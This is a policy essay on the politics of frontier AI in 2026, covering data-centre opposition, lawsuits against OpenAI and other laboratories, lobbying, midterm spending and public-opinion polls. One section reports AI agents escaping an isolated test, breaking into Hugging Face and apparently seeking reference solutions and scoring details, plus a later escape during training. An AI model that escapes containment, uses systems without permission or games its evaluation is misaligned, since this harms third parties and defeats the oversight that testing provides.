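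So far, the votes have done little to slow data centre construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval. But a count of delays leaves out projects that companies abandon early, such as the $900 million centre that Smartland Energy proposed in Upper Sandusky and dropped after residents filled the public meetings. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, found that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025. The report's author told WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) that part of the increase in opposition may reflect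 more construction and press coverage.

Limits on data centers may help companies that already have sites, because new competitors will find it harder to build. OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest sites are behind schedule. Elections for governor matter more to them than any town vote. Texas has about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites analysts who expect tighter oversight rather than broad bans and note that projects can move to other states.

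### Could discontent stall AI as it stalled nuclear power?

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that a technology can work well and still lose politically. In the mid-1950s, engineers connected the first civilian reactors to the grid and had good reason to expect a nuclear future. The American and Soviet governments both badly wanted nuclear power, but its growth in the United States stalled after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and even the Soviet government grew wary after Chernobyl.

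Leicht expects several things to cause the same trouble for AI. An accident could quickly turn the public against it. Groups with something to lose could resist, as American dockworkers did when they stopped a plan to automate the ports, and AI threatens office workers, who are richer and far more numerous than dockworkers. Many other people will fear rapid change. He also warns the industry against tying itself to one party, because the other will eventually return to power and want to undo what its rivals did. He advises people who want AI to advance quickly to take disasters seriously, offer displaced workers something better than vague gains for the whole economy, and give opponents a proper political outlet.

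The nuclear comparison is imperfect. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity had slowed. The accident did serious further damage to an industry that was already weakening. AI companies have plenty of customers, and they can train a model in another state or country if one town turns them away. The AI industry also kept growing after an accident of its own, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

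Leicht was right about the party risk, though Republican voters and candidates turned against data centres as well. His point about outlets helps to explain what happened in November. A resident of Upper Sandusky who distrusted AI companies could collect signatures and win a vote, but an office worker whose employer replaces her with an AI agent has no similar vote. The discontent Leicht fears most may therefore be still to come.

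### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

Courts can act against a developer even if the legislature has passed no law about frontier AI, because plaintiffs can rely on general laws about unfair business practices and public harm. In the most important case, California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could find and exploit software flaws, and the agents reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California says about 700 agents took part.

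Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the test's reference solutions. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. The damage was small, since the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", said the main model involved had been running with reduced safeguards, and promised better isolation and monitoring.

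A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, as City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a subpoena in October and sued on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out his two legal claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.
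- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people, the traditional examples being a blocked road or foul air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs its social value.

The deception claim looks easier to prove, because courts routinely compare documents with public statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time the state sued. OpenAI may have reasons for the difference, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean the agent attacked anyone.

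The nuisance claim is harder to establish because most of the harm is still a risk. American courts disagree about how much nuisance law covers. California's courts held paint manufacturers responsible for promoting lead paint for homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law does not cover making and selling a lawful product. Bonta can partly answer that objection because his case concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not only what it sells. He also describes a training run on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent allegedly escaped. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

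The state wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. For 80 incidents and two named defendants, that would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, although California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately and reached far larger totals. The serious threats are court orders to change how OpenAI works and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That is a fair objection about who should be regulated, but a weak defence to a claim about OpenAI's own statements. No court had ruled on either claim by mid-November.

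### A request to freeze the frontier

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in the same court against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want the judge to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

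The plaintiffs' theory also rests on the Unfair Competition Law. They say the companies are violating California's policy in favour of safe frontier AI, creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computers. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes executives on the destruction of civilisation and cites a November 10 securities filing in which Anthropic acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs add that California law bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI acted autonomously.

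The case is stronger morally than legally. In their complaint, the nonprofits argue that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, and it is hard to think of another whose leaders speak so openly about the possibility of killing everyone. Under the law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, from Boston 25 News, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so the claim has some chance.

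Enforcing the ban would be harder. If Google trained a model better at chemistry but worse at programming than its current one, a judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable". The order would not bind Microsoft or any Chinese developer. Many judges would also hesitate to halt an industry that Congress has left alone. When a Hawaii resident sued OpenAI in 2025, the company argued that AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's account in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Waldron's objection to unelected judges is weaker here than in constitutional cases, because California's legislature could overturn the result by amending the statute.

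Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

Lawsuits can affect a company well before judgment. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Pusateri then said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The July break-in was also reason enough for a pause, so the decision can't be attributed to Florida's suit alone. In October, eight more states sued. Their requests include an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

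A developer that sells shares to the public must disclose serious risks to investors, and a plaintiff suing the developer can then quote the disclosure as an admission. Lawyers may therefore advise executives to say less about these risks, which would leave the public less informed.

### Researchers who can leave

A developer can replace most employees who leave, but very few researchers anywhere know how to improve a frontier model. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the best drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. When one of them leaves, a rival often gains the skill the company loses. Executives therefore tolerate public criticism from these researchers that would end most other employees' careers.

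Researchers have used their position inside AI companies to ask for a slower pace and more regulation. More than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". At OpenAI, researchers openly criticised a political group that opposed regulation, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned donation to it. Employees say they also helped to move OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent auditing. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the growing abilities of its models ultimately drove its policies. Both accounts could be true, and executives had also begun to see some regulation as inevitable, which gave them another reason to adapt.

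Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew attention partly because several colleagues who stayed endorsed his criticism of the company's safety practices. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

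On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged everyone at the frontier companies who puts safety first to leave. His advice conflicts with what the researchers at OpenAI seem to have achieved from inside. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining from within "voice". He noted that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to go, which leaves nobody to complain. If every safety-minded researcher followed Bengio's advice, the companies would lose their best-informed critics as well as talent. But managers have little reason to heed a complaint from someone they know will never resign. A few departures as public as Coxon's may strengthen the people who stay, while a mass departure would help only if the companies could not replace those who left.

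Management also has leverage over staff. On October 1, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" its work requires. It did not cite their opinions as a reason, and a company whose models can break into other firms' systems has good cause to guard its secrets. Still, the dismissals could discourage employees from taking safety concerns outside the company.

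Staff pressure complicates a developer's dealings with government. Researchers made it harder for Anthropic to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and OpenAI may also need its researchers to accept any agreement it signs. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Palmer Luckey objects to unelected executives limiting the military, and his objection applies equally to researchers. The researchers can answer that they see how the models behave months before any official does. Their influence makes it harder to believe a chief executive who promises to supply the government with whatever it wants, and easier to believe one who promises to slow down.

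## Should a developer comply with government, resist it or try to shape it?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, but they have dealt with the Trump administration very differently. OpenAI became a partner on January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, when he announced Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank would invest billions of dollars in American data centres. Anthropic spent the following months opposing a Trump-backed plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Investor.bg's *Докато се бори с конкуренцията от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian retelling of a CNBC report, describes the contrast as it stood in October 2025. Both companies have since mixed cooperation with resistance, and both have tried to change the rules they work under, so their record allows a rough comparison.

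### Accepting terms and negotiating exceptions

A developer that complies gives up some control over its product in the hope of winning contracts, permission to release its models and official goodwill. OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes in February 2026, and in June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked. It gained the Pentagon's business and avoided an export order like Anthropic's.

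Goodwill from some officials did not protect OpenAI from others. The Federal Trade Commission sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). California, Florida and eight other states sued OpenAI, and the White House could not make a state attorney general drop a case. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have brought lawsuits regardless of the company's politics. Still, a developer that makes concessions to one part of government can't expect credit for them from the other parts.

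A developer that negotiates exceptions is trying to keep both the contract and its principles. This worked for Anthropic under two administrations but failed once Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule covered every supplier. OpenAI signed its contract, then won extra wording on surveillance a few days later. It had unusual leverage that week because the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and wanted the new deal to succeed.

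Anthropic also negotiated its way out of the June export order, but only by accepting closer government testing and a stricter filter on Fable.

### What refusal cost and gained

A developer that refuses a government demand aims to protect a principle while relying on the courts to limit retaliation. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon, it forecast losses of several billion dollars in 2026. It was more cautious in the prospectus it published in October before selling shares, writing that it "may experience material revenue losses", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Government agencies provided less than 1 per cent of its revenue, so nearly all the damage would have to come from private customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors the dispute could lead customers to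 delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections.

A plaintiff has reason to describe its losses as large, while a company selling shares has reason to describe its losses as manageable, although investors can sue if it hides them. Neither of the two documents includes a measured figure for the losses.

The gains are just as hard to measure. Within days of the designation, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* says that most of the company's fights with the White House improved its reputation with the engineers it wants to recruit. Those engineers matter more to Anthropic than the government's business does. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and $35 billion of revenue in the year to September, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Government agencies brought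 in no more than 1% of that revenue, which is the average contribution of 53 employees. Accepting the Pentagon's terms could have cost Anthropic more than refusing them if it had driven away even 53 of its best researchers.

Investors also stayed with the company. Within days of the government's attack, an essay on Podbean concluded from a financial contract designed to track Anthropic's value that the attack had been good for business, at least temporarily. Anthropic was worth $380 billion when it raised money in February, according to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. By late May it was worth about $965 billion, and Particle News reports that its annualised revenue had risen from roughly $14 billion to $47 billion over the same months.

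These figures do not show that refusal caused the growth. Anthropic's valuation was $183 billion the previous autumn and had already doubled by February. Claude's app had been climbing the charts since a Super Bowl advertisement three weeks before the designation, and Anthropic was releasing stronger models. Revenue also grew faster than the valuation, so investors paid about $27 per dollar of annual revenue in February but about $21 in May. That fall might reflect political risk, or it might be what usually happens as a company gets bigger.

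The cause of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is equally unclear. Revenue grew by about 45 per cent, which was slow by the company's standards, and the quarter began just as Fable was coming back from the export order. Mowshowitz mostly attributes the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Anyone who credits refusal with the spring growth has to explain why it didn't also cause the summer slowdown.

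A better test would compare Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar firms that do no military work, before and after February 27. Anthropic could run it from its own records. Until somebody does, the safest conclusion is that a rich company with popular products survived a refusal that courts partly protected. That is little evidence that a startup earning half its revenue from the Pentagon could do the same.

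### What Anthropic told its investors

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks to the business. The descriptions of political risks are unusually frank, although they do not name Trump. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its public positions and its executives' remarks "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". The company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. It listed the Pentagon designation, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and the possible return of export controls among its open disputes. Nolan's account of the political risks also includes nationalization.

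Companies that depend on government work routinely disclose such risks. SpaceX told investors that it could lose contracts if its relations with federal agencies worsened. Anthropic warned more broadly that the government's opinion of it could affect even customers who have nothing to do with the government. Lawyers write these passages partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a long list is poor evidence that any one risk is likely.

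Anthropic also said it expected to continue supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) reports Axios's reading that the company does not plan to change its behaviour. Because Anthropic disclosed this, shareholders who bought in November will have little basis to complain later that they were not told.

Despite their conflict, Anthropic and the Trump administration sometimes cooperated. Trump mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September, but his administration signed the White House Accord with Anthropic that month, and the two men had dinner in October.

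### Hiring people the government knows

Former officials on a developer's board know who makes decisions in government and what worries those people, and their presence can reassure a suspicious administration. In February 2026, Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone in 2024, a retired general whom Trump chose to run the National Security Agency in 2018 and who stayed in the job under Biden.

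Liddell was appointed about two weeks before Hegseth designated the company. His appointment did not prevent the designation, but a single director could hardly have settled a dispute that was already months old, and he may have helped in ways that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic had also hired from the other party, including Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. Trump's allies treated such hires as proof that the company was partisan.

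Political connections lose value when the politician leaves office. In a 2012 study, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24 per cent. Clients had apparently been paying for access as well as expertise. The AI industry now faces the same problem. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that by early October the industry's leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House.

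### Lobbying

Lobbying is cheaper than a lawsuit and less visible than an election campaign. According to LegiList, which republishes federal disclosures, Anthropic spent $250,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2024 and more than eight times as much in the third quarter of 2026.

| Federal lobbying, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.56m | about $1.0m |
| April to June | $1.97m | about $1.2m |
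| July to September | $2.11m | $1.53m |
| Nine months | $5.64m | $3.75m |

OpenAI's first-quarter figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and both second-quarter figures come from Quartz (2026). Infobae is the source for the third quarter. These sums were records for both companies but ordinary for the technology industry. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue.

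The companies' lobbying has aims beyond fighting regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists discussed children's safety online, chip exports and a bill to make data centre developers pay for their own electricity. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed security testing, oversight of frontier models and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says of this mixture, "No single playbook covers that." Federal disclosures list the bills but not the side a company took, so they can't show whether its lobbyists argue for what its executives say in public.

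Amba Kak, who helps to run the AI Now Institute and advised the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, thinks the industry did well overall. It failed to get Congress to block state AI laws, she says in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), but little else changed in regulation. She attributes the government's preference for informal signals over enforceable rules to the lobbying. The administration favoured light rules anyway, so it is hard to say how much difference the lobbying made. The policy analyst Gregory Allen points out that policy now often takes the form of a letter to one company, which is a drawback for the companies themselves. Anthropic received such a letter in June, towards the end of what was then its most expensive quarter of lobbying.

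### Money in the midterms

Election spending can help allies win and frighten other politicians into avoiding the subject. The main instrument is the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and modelled on the cryptocurrency group Fairshake, wants one national framework for AI in place of differing state laws. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, then founded Public First to back candidates who favour regulation. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up a separate committee to oppose state rules.

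The figures for money raised come from federal election records that Scripps News reviewed in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Most of the other figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, about half |
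| Raised | $125m | $80m |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Costly defeat | Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | Alex Bores, New York House primary |

Leading the Future's success rate looks much better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED analysis summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million backing Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and she lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The two big networks put $50.7 million into primaries and then largely withdrew. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections,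 according to an Intercept analysis cited in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

The Bores race shows that spending totals explain little about who wins. Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future chose him as its first target. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) noted that the attack initially helped him because it gave a little-known candidate a famous enemy. Leading the Future eventually spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost in June. Either the attacks were far more effective per dollar than the support, or something other than AI money decided the race.

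The victory also cost a $25 million donation, which Brockman dropped after the race under pressure from OpenAI's staff. Some winning candidates have also disappointed their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI regulation.

Public First elected fewer people, but two of them, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, had written major AI laws as state legislators. They will find it harder to pass a federal law than their opponents will to stop one because AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded reporters after the election.

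For OpenAI, the greater risk may be its president's association with the losing party. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million in the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, is already promising technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Anthropic has spread its support a little more widely between the parties. Public First supported some Republicans, and the company's own committee, which employees fund with up to $5,000 each a year, will give to both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

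### The charge of regulatory capture

A developer can also ask to be regulated. Binding rules would stop less careful competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less safety work, and would replace a minister's discretion with requirements the developer could read in advance. Anthropic gave the first reason when it supported California's SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models would have growing incentives to cut their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete.

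In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said hurt startups. Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because companies care far more about the rules for their industry than the public does and have more money to influence them.

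Sacks denied that he was singling Anthropic out. MEXC's *OpenAI selaras dengan Trump sementara Anthropic melawan regulasi* quotes him as saying that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government, and that the company was presenting itself as a victim over a policy disagreement. His reply was fair in October 2025 but became less convincing four months later.

People who want strong regulation make the charge too. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, believes many companies' fears about safety are genuine. But he says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". American developers are spending enormous sums while cheaper, freely downloadable Chinese models trail theirs by only a few months. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London,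 finds it suspicious that the American companies began asking for a slower pace at this point. She thinks they have both safety and commercial concerns. OpenAI's request for antitrust protection fits von Thun's fear, although companies do need to warn each other about dangerous flaws.

Loke's mixture of motives is common in the history of regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle described it in 1983 using laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly liked them because they removed the legal competition. The law made the bootleggers richer even though the Baptists were sincere. It is therefore more useful to judge whether a law is capture by looking at who pays for it, whether it shuts out rivals, and whether it binds the company that asked for it than by arguing about what Amodei really believes.

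### SB 53 as a test case

SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports, protects whistleblowers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its costs fall mainly on developers above a revenue threshold, including Anthropic. But Anthropic had published a safety policy since 2023, so it could comply at lower cost than a competitor starting from scratch. People who suspect regulatory capture can reasonably point to this advantage, since a company gains when the state makes its rivals spend money on measures the company already has.

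SB 53 does little to keep companies out of the market. Startups below its revenue threshold are exempt from the heavier duties, and no developer needs permission to release a model. Sacks had a stronger point about the combined burden of many different state laws.

The law binds Anthropic, which supported it, less clearly than it seemed to in 2025. The company is covered, but many of its models fall below the law's computing threshold. Anthropic disclosed this and asked for a lower threshold, which would cover more of its own models as well as other companies'. If it had kept quiet, it would have received credit for supporting a law that largely didn't apply to its products.

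On balance, Anthropic's support for SB 53 looks sincere, though the law cost the company little. An Anthropic-funded group later helped to elect Wiener, the law's author. That doesn't change who bears the law's costs, but it is a reason to scrutinize his next bill.

Amodei supports controls on selling advanced chips to China. Under these controls, Nvidia loses sales and Chinese developers lose computing power, but Anthropic gives up nothing. The controls may still be good policy, because a rule can protect national security and enrich its supporters at once. But legislators should give Anthropic's endorsement of them less weight than its endorsement of SB 53, and look for evidence from people with nothing to gain.

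Asking for rules can also backfire on a developer. A jailbreak prompted officials to act in June, but Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 21* that Anthropic was the obvious target because it had worked harder than any other developer to tell Washington to fear models like its own.

### When each strategy makes sense

Compliance is usually right when an order is lawful, the harm from obeying is small or reversible, and a delay would do serious damage. Anthropic obeyed the export order within hours and negotiated afterwards. A lawsuit might have established a useful principle, but Fable could have been obsolete by the time a court ruled.

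Exceptions are easiest for a developer to obtain when the government badly needs the product and has not yet adopted a general rule against them. They should be narrow enough for an officer to apply without calling the developer, and the contract should specify what happens if either side changes its mind. Otherwise, the next official to review the exceptions can treat them as an insult.

Refusal suits a developer that can afford to lose the customer, has a specific objection it can explain in public, and works in a country whose courts can act within weeks. Anthropic met all three conditions in February. It had billions in cash, it objected to two uses, and a judge suspended most of the government's measures within a month. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling has made refusal riskier for the next supplier, since the government can now exclude a company for limits that the company might build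 into a future model.

Former officials and lobbyists are most useful for details, such as the wording of a testing standard or the name of the person who can correct a mistake. Election money is better at blocking laws than at passing them, and it works best on subjects that voters ignore. Voters no longer ignore AI. By election day, two-thirds of them thought it would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, and candidates backed by an AI company's money had to explain that support.

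The value of each strategy changes with the government. From January, Democrats will control Congress while Trump keeps control of the agencies, so a developer will need to satisfy both committees that can subpoena its emails and officials who can stop its next release. Concessions that please one may anger the other. In 2029 a new president could cancel any private understanding, and may hold the developer's donations to the previous president's campaigns against it. A statute is harder to undo because Congress would have to repeal it. Binding law is therefore the best strategy for a developer that expects to operate under several presidents, provided it can accept its opponents enforcing that law.

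## Do warnings and self-restraint earn a developer public trust?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic warned the public about their technology, delayed some of their work and published accounts of their models' misbehaviour. Americans were already wary of AI, and there is little sign that these steps have made them trust the industry more.

### What the polls measure

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September,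 found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely.

This opinion predates the incidents of 2026. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reported a survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported similar caution. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes the most recent poll below, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

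| Poll | Respondents | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly, at the right pace or too slowly | About 60% too quickly, 6% too slowly |
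| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Adults | AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

These figures don't show a trend, because the pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Fox's December question also made caution easy to choose, since few people object to being careful. Fox has asked another question, about worry, more than once, and it gives better evidence of a trend. In December 2025, 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

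Unease about AI is common in both parties, but more so among Democrats. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with half of Republicans. In the ABC poll, 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans called AI bad for society. Differences by age are less consistent. In January, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to tell Fox that the use of AI was moving too fast, but in October AP-NORC found more concern among the young.

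People distrust AI companies, but they distrust the government at least as much, so a voter who distrusts a developer does not necessarily want officials to make its decisions. An opinion column, Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), cites a Pew survey in which 60 per cent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves and 67 per cent did not trust the government to regulate AI. When Fox asked in December who should oversee the technology, 28 per cent chose the industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress, a statistical tie given the three-point margin of error.

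Polls like these measure only part of perceived legitimacy. Half of the ABC respondents said AI was good for them personally, though most thought it was bad for society. In Suchman's terms, AI has some pragmatic legitimacy but is short on moral legitimacy. The questions are also about AI or its makers in general, so the answers can't show whether Anthropic's restraint made people trust it more than its rivals.

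### The dilemma of warning

A developer that calls its own product dangerous risks convincing officials that a private company should not control it. If officials don't believe the warning, it looks like advertising or an attempt to get regulation that favors the developer.

Anthropic's warnings met with both belief and dismissal in 2026. Officials' belief in them probably contributed to the June export order. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

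Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, calls criticism "criti-hype" when it accepts a company's claims about its product and then demands protection from that product. Prospect explains that such criticism makes the original claims more believable. For example, a newspaper that warns a chatbot could swing an election also tells advertisers that the chatbot is very persuasive. Prospect considers the companies' warnings both sincere and good publicity.

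Vinsel's idea is a good reason to check a company's claims before repeating them, but it can't show which are false. The break-ins of 2026 confirmed the warnings about hacking, but predictions that AI will soon overpower humanity still depend much more on the judgement of the people making them.

The timing of some warnings also aroused suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that in June, Anthropic suggested a slowdown or pause only days after it reportedly filed to sell shares. But Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI grew more powerful. Drawing on long experience of corporate spin, Albergotti concludes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that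 Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it".

Albergotti also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical. He argues that if the people who fear AI most are building it, they make it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. This objection is harder to rebut than the charge that the company's warnings are marketing, because it applies even if the warnings are sincere.

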